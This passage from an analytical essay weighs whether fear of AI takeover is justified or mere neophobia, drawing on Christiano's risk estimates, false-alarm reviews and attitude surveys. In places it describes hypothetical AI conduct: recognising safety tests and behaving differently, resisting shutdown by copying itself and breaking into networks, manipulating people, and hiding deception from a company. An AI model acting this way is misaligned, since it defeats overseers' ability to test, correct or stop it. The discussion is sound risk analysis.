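Bengio does think people can justifiably take precautions while they are still unsure. His example is a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, when Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10%. Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play this possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare for it. Fermi's standard was reasonable for a scientist announcing a result, and Szilard's was reasonable for somebody deciding what to do. If Bengio is right, a person can call for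 precautions against AI without being alarmist, provided they don't present a possibility as a certainty.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio (2024) responds to the objection that concern about an AI catastrophe amounts to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, however doubtful it is, because the possible reward is infinite. The comparison would be fair if someone demanded a halt to all research because of a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe. It is much less apt for a chance of several per cent, since people buy insurance and build flood defences against smaller risks. So whether the objection succeeds depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and Bengio and his critics disagree about that.

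### Hinton and Christiano in November 2026

Three years after leaving Google, Hinton was no less worried. At the Hinton Lectures, which he hosts in Toronto, he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that we do not know how to keep it under control. He said the central difficulty is that being intelligent is very different from wanting what we want.

Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened his lectures of 9 to 11 November by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" as humans do today, and that anyone trying to stop them would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and said that humanity would no longer govern itself even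 if nobody did.

His estimates of the risk have varied with the question and the date:

| Date (2026) | Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% |
| 9 September | The same within three years | 15% |
| 9 November | Takeover within three years if developers go as fast as they can | "something like a coin flip" |
| 16 November | Takeover within one year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

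The coin-flip estimate assumes that nobody slows down, and the September figures don't, so they can't be compared directly. The two single-year estimates are more comparable, and the later one is more than twice the earlier. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), his view changed partly because AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Those results are good evidence of rapidly growing ability but much weaker evidence about whether the systems would try to take over.

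Steven Pinker's complaint about "moods with decimal points" would apply to these figures too, and Christiano partly concedes the point. He wrote in September that his numbers express his subjective beliefs and his rough sense of how big the problem is, and that he has no model that produces precise or stable estimates. Someone could reasonably reject all four numbers and still find the argument behind them worrying.

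Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, objects that Christiano's conduct undermines his warnings, since a man who believed them would be unlikely to sit on the board of a company building the technology. Christiano says he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion, and because frontier developers can improve matters without waiting for one another. He may be wrong, and the company may go on much as before with a respected critic on its board. But engineers who think a plant is unsafe do sometimes stay to fix it, so his place on the board is weak evidence that he doesn't mean what he says.

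### Turing, Wiener, Good and the Luddite Award

The worry about control is much older than the systems that now prompt it. Alan Turing expected machines to take control. He said on the BBC in 1951 that people might keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that even then humans would feel greatly humbled as a species.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, came closer to the present argument. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he wrote that if machines act too fast for people to interfere effectively, we had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He was describing the problem of the chatbot and its raters decades before anyone trained a chatbot that way.

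In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, added the feedback loop. Swoboda and colleagues credit him with the idea that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could do so repeatedly until it was far more intelligent than people. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

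These warnings from Turing and Wiener count against the idea that people only began to worry about AI when ChatGPT came out. They don't entirely rule out neophobia, because computers were new in 1951. But both men were enthusiasts who helped create the field, so they are unlikely to have disliked new machines. The age of their warnings is not evidence that they were correct, however.

ITIF, the think tank that proposed the tech panic cycle, used to give an annual Luddite Award. In January 2016 it gave the 2015 award to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse. Its president, Robert Atkinson, said that luminaries such as Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had contributed to the hand-wringing. He said that neither was personally a Luddite, but that they had encouraged Luddites by demonising AI.

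Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that a definition of Luddite that includes Turing, Wiener and Bill Gates is a strange one. He compared the charge to accusing nuclear engineers of Luddism for pointing out that a fission reaction needs controlling. Engineers who work on containment want the reactor to run, and they think it would be of little use if it melted down.

Russell's comparison with nuclear engineers shows that people can worry about controlling a technology without opposing it. It doesn't fully answer Atkinson, who had accused Musk and Hawking of frightening the public, whatever their own attitude to technology. A nuclear engineer could do that too, by exaggerating the chance of a meltdown. Nuclear engineers can also support their warnings better than AI researchers can, because they understand how a chain reaction runs out of control and can measure how close a reactor is to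 it. The comparison doesn't show how dangerous AI is, and somebody still has to establish that.

Hinton, Bengio and Christiano fit Russell's description fairly well. Bengio has worked on using AI to discover drugs and fight climate change, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Christiano wants developers to slow down immediately, but Gibbs reports that by this he means "not training GPT-7" rather than abandoning AI. Someone afraid of AI as such would probably want to get rid of existing models.

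### Is the real danger human misuse?

Manfred Kets de Vries thinks the people who misuse AI are a more serious threat than AI itself, and many other critics agree. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct an ambitious version of this objection, which they call the argument from human frailty. It holds that AI could threaten humanity's existence only if people were careless, malicious or short-sighted in designing, using or regulating it. We have good reasons to reduce those failings anyway, and doing so will also reduce the existential risk, so there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

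Their main reply is that people may have to study AI takeovers to find out which failings matter. For example, a regulator could sensibly approve any model that behaves well in a test, unless models can tell when they are being tested. In that case the policy is reckless, and the regulator would learn that only from people who had thought about models that resist control.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that every disaster would require a human failing. Separate teams might each publish a harmless advance, and the combination might be dangerous. A defender of the argument could call this carelessness because somebody should have checked the combination. But if any harm counts as human frailty once we trace the decisions back far enough, the claim is true of every technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity might get only one chance with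 a superintelligence, whereas people have usually learned to manage other technologies by making mistakes with them.

These replies refute the claim that nobody needs to study loss of control, but they don't show that it is a bigger danger than misuse. The two dangers also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Much of Christiano's case rests on ordinary human weakness. He told Patel that the leading AI companies' security was too poor to stop theft, and Constantin reports him saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company slowed down for safety and a rival country stole its models, the rival could race ahead with them. Better security would help prevent theft and make it easier to slow down.

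An AI system could also recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against one another, as Christiano described in his second lecture. If a government then tried to shut it down, an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether AI was causing the trouble or the government was abusing AI.

Some protections against misuse would do little to prevent loss of control. A law that punishes people who use AI to make weapons may deter a terrorist, but it doesn't protect against a system that disobeys a well-meaning user. Critics who want to focus on misuse need a separate reason to think that AI systems won't disobey their users.

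### Would people have many chances to intervene?

Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof computer is "don't build one," which Swoboda and colleagues treat as the shortest version of what they call the checkpoints argument. On this view, several things would have to go wrong before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, and people could intervene at each point. They could decline to build it, keep control of its electricity and chips, keep it away from weapons, and refuse to automate the whole economy. As a last resort, they could switch it off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice if computers were trying to exterminate them, and then turn the computers off.

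The AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive because it would need them to supply energy and hardware, much as people need plants for oxygen. This is reasonable, at least for the early stages. But depending on human workers gives a system a reason to keep them working, not a reason to obey them. Christiano's definition of a takeover includes cases where most people survive.

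Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence are nearly useless. By definition, such a system would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, break into military networks instead of waiting for permission, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would do enormous damage.

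Much of this follows from defining a superintelligence as a machine that can outwit everyone. The reply leaves open whether anyone will build such a machine, and whether it would have time to prepare before somebody noticed. A system that was brilliant at mathematics but mediocre at deceiving people might well get caught. So if abilities develop unevenly or slowly, the later checkpoints are more useful than Swoboda and colleagues allow, but if Christiano is right about six months of explosive progress, the checkpoints are about as useless as Swoboda and colleagues say.

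They find the decision whether to build such a system more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and cooperate in not building it. Models have often developed abilities that no one predicted, and researchers still understand little about how the models work inside. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023. That evidence looks somewhat weaker since September 2026, when the heads of several of the same companies backed a coordinated slowdown, though a company gives up less by backing a joint slowdown than by stopping alone.

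A related hope is that AI will fail in small ways before it fails catastrophically, and that people will learn from the small failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that nobody knows how fast AI will take off or how a future system might fail, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst. That is true, but it doesn't make the hope unreasonable, and small failures have come first. A better reply is that people can draw the wrong lesson from small failures. If a company penalises every bluff it catches its chatbot making, the chatbot may bluff less, or it may bluff in ways the company can't catch, and the company might not be able to tell which for quite a while.

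Christiano accepts that people can still intervene, which his proposals assume, but he worries that their means of doing so are inadequate. "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough," he said in his third lecture, so developers should slow down now until they are able to slow down later. He wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft, which he thinks would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. According to Constantin, Christiano told Patel that a pause would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but he also admitted that his view is not widely held.

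## Do past false alarms count against this one?

Paul Christiano's case for slowing down rests on how developers train AI and how fast it is improving, and stories about coffee or the year 2000 bug are no reply to it. But most people can't judge that case themselves. They can ask how many alarming predictions by clever people have come true. If hardly any have, that is some reason to doubt the prediction about AI too.

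The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun has compared fear of AI doom to old fears about coffee, as the blogger algon33 notes in *the doomers were right* (2025). Scott Alexander attacked this "coffeepocalypse" argument in 2024, pointing out that people have also feared things that did happen, so one mistaken fear shows no more than one justified fear would. Anyone who uses such examples as a rule of thumb has to show that false alarms are more common than real dangers that people ignored.

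Alexander admitted that his own side argues in the same way. Stuart Russell often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that an expert once wrongly thought something was impossible, which is very slight evidence that superintelligence is possible.

Even coffee is a doubtful example of a false alarm. Rulers feared coffee houses because rebels might meet there, and rebels did meet there. algon33 also points out that machines put textile workers out of work and that books made people worse at reciting epic poems, but thinks these inventions were worth it.

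The podcasters Malcolm and Simone Collins replied to Alexander by looking for patterns that separate accurate predictions of doom from inaccurate ones. They think legitimate concerns tend to come with something people can do about them. That test is questionable, since a disease can be real even if nobody has a cure. But comparing true warnings with false ones is the right method, and better than offering another anecdote. It requires a list of warnings that weren't picked to make a point, and the closest things to such a list cover health and the environment.

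### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a book about real dangers that people failed to act on despite warnings. Its editors also asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, in which a government took precautions against a danger that didn't exist, but received no suitable ones.

Hansen and Tickner looked for past false alarms and describe their search in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's 2013 sequel. The chapter builds on a 2007 paper by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms,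 most of them from a few books and reports.

Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have acted against the suspected risk, for instance with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence had to show with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. High confidence starts at 67% on the scale they used, which comes from the UN's climate panel. For the later evidence, Hansen and Tickner looked first for a verdict from an international body such as the World Health Organization, then for one from a national body such as the Royal Society, and turned to individual papers only if they found neither.

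| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The swine flu alarm began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died after a forced march. Their virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and its appearance fitted theories that flu epidemics recur at regular intervals. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American. No epidemic came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme over a possible link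 to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths, and it was more common among vaccinated people.

The other three false alarms did less harm. In 1977 the American government required a warning label on saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer, through a mechanism that appears irrelevant in humans. The Food and Drug Administration approved no new uses of food irradiation between the late 1960s and the early 1980s, although all the later reviews found irradiated food safe for consumers. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture arranged for farmers to plant extra corn in case a disease called Southern corn leaf blight ruined the harvest again. The blight returned but was much milder, probably because of the weather. Two of the four false alarms were about natural diseases, so neophobia about technology can't explain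 them.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, and that fear of false alarms should not stop governments from taking precautions. They add that governments can quickly catch over-regulation, though in their own example, food irradiation, this took more than a decade.

### How far the review can be trusted

The number four depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children, and scientists have thoroughly refuted it, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. But critics of AI fear are complaining about alarms in general, whether or not a regulator acted on them.

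Hansen and Tickner found 28 real risks and 4 false alarms, so about one in eight was false. This excludes the undecided cases and the two categories in which the critics had left out another risk. The share rises to 35% if all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, and to 63% if every undecided case was false too.

The 28 "real" risks are open to challenge too. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that a risk could count as real under the criteria even if nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some of his examples, the reviewers treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a disputed statistical association as proof of a cause. The list even includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the Food and Drug Administration regards as generally safe.

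Many of the 88 cases come from the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which argues that in some cases people exaggerated a very small risk or failed to compare it with a product's benefits. Showing that the risk exists doesn't answer that criticism. Likewise, a warning about AI can be alarmist even if the risk is real.

The review also cannot show how often warnings in general come true, because Hansen and Tickner started from disputed cases. This left out warnings that everyone now accepts and trivial scares that nobody wrote about. Their comparison with missed warnings has a similar weakness, because the agency had deliberately collected missed warnings. They also favour precaution and suspect some industries of alleging over-regulation as a deliberate strategy. But even if Cox is right about some of the doubtful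 cases, the review reflects badly on the critics whose lists it checked, because they had counted the hole in the ozone layer, global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer as false alarms.

None of the 88 cases is much like AI. They are mostly about chemicals, foods, medicines, radiation and disease. A government that finds it was wrong about asbestos can send people to remove it without facing the resistance that an uncontrollable AI might put up.

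### What true warnings had in common

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a fairer sample, though a smaller and older one, in *True Warnings and False Alarms*. It consisted of 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971. An earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had chosen the cases because they were controversial, not because he thought the warnings were wrong. According to a review of the book in *Resources* magazine, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid.

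He then did what the Collinses recommend and compared the two groups. Warnings were more often true when they came from normal research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or a campaign group. They were also more often true when they appeared in isolation than when the news was already full of other health threats. Warnings that journalists or campaigners had pushed unusually hard were as likely to be true as the rest.

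Warnings about losing control of AI only partly fit the profile of a true warning. Bengio and Russell work at recognised institutions, but their central claim is an argument about future systems, not an ordinary research result. The warnings also come amid many others about AI, on subjects from jobs to deepfakes, which counts slightly against them. The hype, which critics often mention, shouldn't count either way. All of this is weak evidence, because 31 old health scares are a small basis for judging a new kind of machine. Rachel Carson was right that the pesticide DDT harmed wildlife, yet her warning fitted neither of Mazur's patterns, because she wrote as a journalist and her readers remembered other recent alarms.

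### Novels, lead and recombinant DNA

Some past fears were never properly tested. Eighteenth-century moralists thought novels would corrupt young readers, but nobody could check because nobody had said exactly what should happen if the moralists were right. People eventually moved on to newer worries, as they did with radio dramas. Such fears are poor evidence about a physical danger.

People who dismissed warnings about industrial substances have often been wrong. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, and Britain banned asbestos in 1999. Doctors warned in 1925 against putting lead in petrol, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. Governments acted much faster on CFCs, the chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators that destroy ozone. Chemists warned about them in 1974, and an international treaty followed in 1987.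 In each case, those who gave the warning could describe how the harm would happen, and other scientists could measure the damage, though measuring it sometimes took decades.

Scientists' fears about their own work are closer to the AI case. The best-known example is the fear of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers learned to make it in the laboratory in the early 1970s. *Trust in Science* quotes a letter in which the biochemist Paul Berg and others warned of "novel types of infectious DNA elements" with unpredictable properties. They were especially worried about inserting genes for bacterial toxins or antibiotic resistance, or sequences from viruses that can cause cancer. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* adds that many of the people doing these experiments were biochemists, who had less experience with biological risks than microbiologists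 did.

The scientists called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to decide how to proceed. Katja Grace, in a case study of the conference, describes a group, mostly scientists, that designed safety guidelines for the research. They agreed that containment should be an essential part of planning any experiment and should match the estimated risk. Researchers resumed the work, and the rules loosened over the following years as the results proved reassuring. Fifty years later, no epidemic of the kind they feared has been confirmed.

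For a critic of AI fear, the recombinant DNA pause is a much better example than radio. The people who gave the warning understood the technology and were holding up their own experiments, yet the danger seems to have been smaller than they thought. The example is harder to use against precautions, because the pause was short and the containment may have prevented accidents. Two of the conference's organisers, Berg and Singer, wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that it marked the beginning of "an exceptional era for science". Containment also suited bacteria well, because researchers could use weakened strains that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Christiano says AI systems, unlike bacteria, can already recognise a safety test and behave differently until it is over.

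Warnings about nuclear weapons are hard to classify as either true warnings or false alarms. The bombs are as destructive as physicists said, but the war that many people expected hasn't happened. Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* argues that dread of the bomb grew into a phobia about nuclear power, which led countries to burn coal instead, and that the resulting air pollution killed hundreds of thousands of people. If so, fear of a real danger led to an excessive fear of a related technology.

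Hansen and Tickner think economics explains more of nuclear power's decline than fear does. By September 1974 American utilities had delayed 57 of their 191 planned reactors by at least a year, and fourteen months later they had deferred 122. The accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame, didn't happen until 1979. So it is uncertain how much harm the fear did. Still, anyone who wants to slow down a technology should ask what people will use in its place.

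### Why a successful warning can look false

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they would have taken "00" to mean 1900. Companies and governments spent years and hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the whole thing had been a scare, but we would expect the same result if the bug was dangerous and programmers had fixed it.

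Many small businesses ignored the warnings about the Y2K bug and had little trouble, which suggests that the most dramatic predictions were exaggerated. However, some of those businesses probably used standard software that its makers had already fixed, so they were better protected than they realised. Most plausibly, the bug was real and the repairs prevented a lot of damage, but people who expected planes to fall out of the sky were alarmist.

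Ozone depletion came to be called a false alarm even faster. Hansen and Tickner found it on a 1994 list of supposed false alarms, seven years after governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

If AI companies slow down and no catastrophe follows, critics can say there was never any danger. But people whose warnings were wrong can also take credit for preventing a disaster that was never going to happen. Programmers who fixed the Y2K bug could at least point to the code they had changed. Someone who claims to have prevented an AI catastrophe should be able to point to a comparable fault that was fixed.

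### What the lists leave out

People who compile lists of silly fears choose fears that now seem silly. Once a warning has proved right, people stop seeing it as a fear, so nobody thinks of the rules on removing asbestos as left over from a panic.

Predictions of extinction have this problem in an extreme form, because no one would survive to record a correct one. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 past technologies had each carried a 10% chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving all of them would be only about 12%, but any survivors would find that all 20 predictions of doom had failed. Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn from their own survival.

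Smaller disasters avoid this difficulty because they leave survivors to count them. If new technologies often came close to wiping out humanity, we would expect history to include several accidents that killed, say, a tenth of the world's population, but it includes none. Their absence is better evidence for the critics than Mueller's list of failed prophecies, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone had predicted a disaster.

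Warnings about something that keeps growing can also be wrong many times before they are right. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), which reads out Alexander's blog, gives the example of a doctor who advises a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an experimental drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. If the patient keeps raising the dose and the doctor keeps objecting, the doctor may look foolish every time until a dose does harm. Each safe dose is good evidence that the same amount is safe, but weaker evidence that a larger amount is.

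AI has already prompted alarms of this kind. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, in case people misused it, and its eventual release did no great harm. That is little reason to think that a system able to do the work of AI researchers would be safe. But anyone who confidently predicted disaster from a particular model that turned out to be harmless deserves less trust about later ones. In the same way, if a doctor had said that 100 milligrams would probably be fatal and the patient survived it, the doctor would deserve less trust about 200.

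### Is AI a normal technology?

How much the record matters also depends on the reference class, the group of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to have large, perhaps transformative effects, but reject treating it as "a separate species" that is highly autonomous and might become superintelligent.

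Part of their argument concerns speed. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, they divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms widely adopt the tool. In their view, most advances in generative AI up to then had been inventions, and diffusion was still a distant goal.

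If that is right, society should have time to adapt. A system would have to do well in minor jobs before anyone gave it important ones, and people would find many of its faults along the way. The record of earlier technologies would then be a good guide to AI, because people mostly learned to manage electricity and cars by using them and fixing what went wrong.

This is a serious argument, but it applies less well to Christiano's worry. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, before any customer buys it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still running itself got into Hugging Face's systems, so slow adoption by customers would not have prevented the break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is therefore more reassuring about sudden mass unemployment than about what happens inside AI companies.

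*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) grants that rival worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. It also calls it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 won new supporters for the view that AI is a normal technology, since one product shouldn't change anyone's mind about the whole future of AI. By the same reasoning, one impressive model shouldn't convert anyone to the opposite view, though a long run of them might.

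The argument has continued into 2026, and *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) treats it as the fundamental one. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from the same year, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it is as weak a reason to think the essay mistaken as neophobia is to think fears about AI mistaken.

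A better reason for treating AI as a special case is that electricity doesn't plan. A power station can fail, but it can't notice that engineers are about to shut it down and try to stop them. If AI systems can, the closest precedents may be other things with their own aims. For example, governments keep armies that could overthrow them, and the armies usually obey, but there have been hundreds of coups. Chimpanzees are stronger than people and have almost no control over what happens to their forests. Neither comparison is very close, since generals aren't vastly more intelligent than ministers, and chimpanzees didn't design or train human beings. But both suggest a much higher risk than the history of electricity does.

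### How much an alarm should change the estimate

Made-up numbers can show how a record of false alarms bears on a new one. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 powerful new technologies would escape human control. Experts raise the alarm over 90% of the dangerous ones and 15% of the others, so an alarm is six times as likely if the danger is real. That makes 18 true alarms and 147 false ones. When experts raise an alarm, the chance that it is true is 18 out of 165, or about 11%, compared with 2% for any technology before an alarm.

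A record of mostly false alarms doesn't show that people can safely ignore the next one. Roughly nine in ten of those alarms would turn out to be false, and people looking back on them might well laugh at the next. But the next alarm would still mean an 11% chance of disaster, which is more than five times the chance before the alarm and well worth acting on.

If experts raised the alarm over 75% of the harmless technologies, as Landau-Taylor's account in Palladium might suggest, there would be 735 false alarms. An alarm would then raise the probability that a technology is harmful only from 2% to 2.4%.

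Nobody knows which of these situations is closer to the truth for AI. The health scares Mazur studied suggest that some alarms are quite informative. He counted 18 true warnings and 13 false ones. If one in ten of the technologies in that period was a real hazard, which is only a guess, then people were about 12 times as likely to raise the alarm over a hazard as over something harmless.

The choice of reference class matters at least as much, because it determines the starting probability:

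| Probability before the alarm | After an alarm six times likelier under real danger | After an alarm 1.2 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.12% |
| 2% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 60% | 23% |

Someone might start near the top of the table if they compare AI with electricity, or near the bottom if they compare it with armies. If people raise alarms over harmless technologies as readily as over dangerous ones, an alarm shouldn't change the probability of danger. It should lower the probability only if people are more likely to raise alarms over harmless technologies, and nobody has shown that they are. A critic who wants to bring a 20% estimate down to 1% therefore has to argue about AI itself, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

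## Does fear of AI come from its newness?

Psychologists can test the charge of neophobia without knowing how dangerous AI is. If newness causes the fear, we should expect the following:

1. People who are less open to new experiences fear AI more.
2. People who know a lot about AI, or use it often, fear it less.
3. The fear fades as AI becomes familiar.
4. People have similar fears about other new technologies.

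Confirming any of these predictions would not prove the charge. Regular users might be less afraid because they have got used to AI, or they might use it because they were never afraid of it. But if most of the predictions fail, it is hard to argue that newness is the main cause of the fear.

### Dread and the unknown

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues studied what makes a technology frightening. They asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on characteristics such as how new the risk was and how much control people had over it. This approach, called the psychometric model, measures perceived risk rather than risk calculated from accident statistics.

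In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic described two main factors, or groups of these ratings that tend to rise and fall together. The "dread" factor combines a feeling of dread with lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential for catastrophe. The "unknown" factor covers risks that people can't observe, that science understands poorly, that cause delayed harm, or that are new. Microwave ovens scored high on the unknown factor and low on dread, while handguns did the opposite. How risky people thought something was, and how strictly they wanted it regulated, depended mostly on dread.

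Newness is therefore only one part of the less influential factor, while lack of control is part of the other, dread. Someone who fears AI because people might be unable to stop it is giving a reason that falls under dread. Dread can mislead people about AI, but being misled in this way is a different mistake from neophobia.

A German survey, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), suggests that newness explains little of why some uses of AI frighten people more than others. The researchers asked 1,100 adults about 71 things AI might do within ten years, with each person rating 15 of them. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average risk rating was +68 for criminals misusing AI, +57 for AI that humans can no longer control, and +36 for AI driving cars. It was −6 for AI keeping elderly people company and −23 for AI being humorous. AI companions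 for elderly people are about as new as self-driving cars, but people rated them much less risky.

A critic could reply that newness raises all the ratings by a similar amount, and that other factors explain the differences between them. The average over all 71 statements was +35, which is consistent with such an effect. Detecting it would require comparing AI with something older.

### Are less open people more afraid?

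Openness to experience is one of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use to describe personality. People who score high on it are curious and imaginative and enjoy novelty. Of the traits that researchers usually measure when they study attitudes to AI, it is the closest to the opposite of neophobia, though not an exact opposite.

Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, predicted that more open people would view AI more favourably. They gave 298 Americans a personality questionnaire and a 12-item scale running from aversion to enthusiasm. The correlation between openness and favourable attitudes was 0.14, which means the two measures share about 2% of their variation (0.14 squared). When they took ten other characteristics into account, the association was no longer statistically significant (β = 0.11, p = 0.065). They had found a weak hint of the predicted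 link, and they said the link needed more research before anyone rejected it entirely.

Two other traits predicted attitudes better. Agreeable people liked AI more (β = 0.27), and people prone to believing in conspiracies liked it less (β = −0.22). Stein and colleagues suggest that both results reflect trust in the people and organisations behind AI. Unlike distrust of novelty, distrust of a company can last long after its products have become familiar.

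Other researchers have found anything from no association with openness to a fairly strong one. Salem, El-Gazar and colleagues (2024), in *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed students at three Saudi universities. Talik (2026), in *The mediating role of positive orientation in the relationship between personality traits*, used a sample chosen to represent Polish adults.

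| Study | Sample | What it measured | Correlation with openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | 298 Americans | General attitude to AI | 0.14 |
| Salem and colleagues | 218 Saudi nursing students | Positive attitudes | 0.50 |
| Salem and colleagues | The same students | Negative attitudes | None reported as significant |
| Brauner and colleagues | 1,100 Germans | Perceived risk of AI | Not significant |
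| Talik | 922 Poles | General attitude to AI | 0.06, not significant |

The Saudi result supports the charge less strongly once liking AI is separated from fearing it. Openness was associated with positive attitudes, such as thinking AI useful, while negative attitudes were associated with agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety). *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* points out that someone can appreciate what AI does for them and still fear its consequences, so the two attitudes need not be opposite ends of one scale. Neophobia is supposed to explain the fear, but openness didn't predict it in the two studies that measured negative attitudes or perceived risk separately.

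These studies could have missed a real effect. Talik measured each trait with only two questions, which makes associations harder to detect, and the Saudi students were volunteers, most of them women. Talik also cites earlier work by Park and Woo that gives the charge more support, in which people who like trying out new information technology consistently had more positive attitudes to AI. But it is not surprising that people who enjoy new technology like a new example of it, and the finding doesn't explain why anyone would expect AI to harm them.

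### Knowledge and use

In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard and two co-authors argue that a lack of education about AI is one of the greatest causes of concern about existential risk. They blame "mass hysteria" for the nearly 34,000 signatures on the 2023 pause letter. Ignorance may explain some of those signatures, but the signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

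There is decent evidence that people who know more about AI are less anxious about it. In a sample of 1,482 students, *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* reports a correlation of −0.43 between the two, much stronger than most of the correlations with openness. The German survey found a weaker link (−0.18) between perceived risk and "AI readiness", which covers people's understanding of AI and their confidence in using it.

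Similarly, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that members of the public who used generative AI more often were less inclined to think that AI with feelings or experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without them. The survey found no such association among AI researchers.

The cause of these correlations is unclear. In the German survey, people who thought AI more beneficial also tended to think it less risky, with a correlation of −0.64. Psychologists have found the same pattern for other technologies, and one explanation is that people adjust the two judgements to fit each other. Someone who finds a chatbot useful at work may therefore come to think AI is safe without learning anything about its risks.

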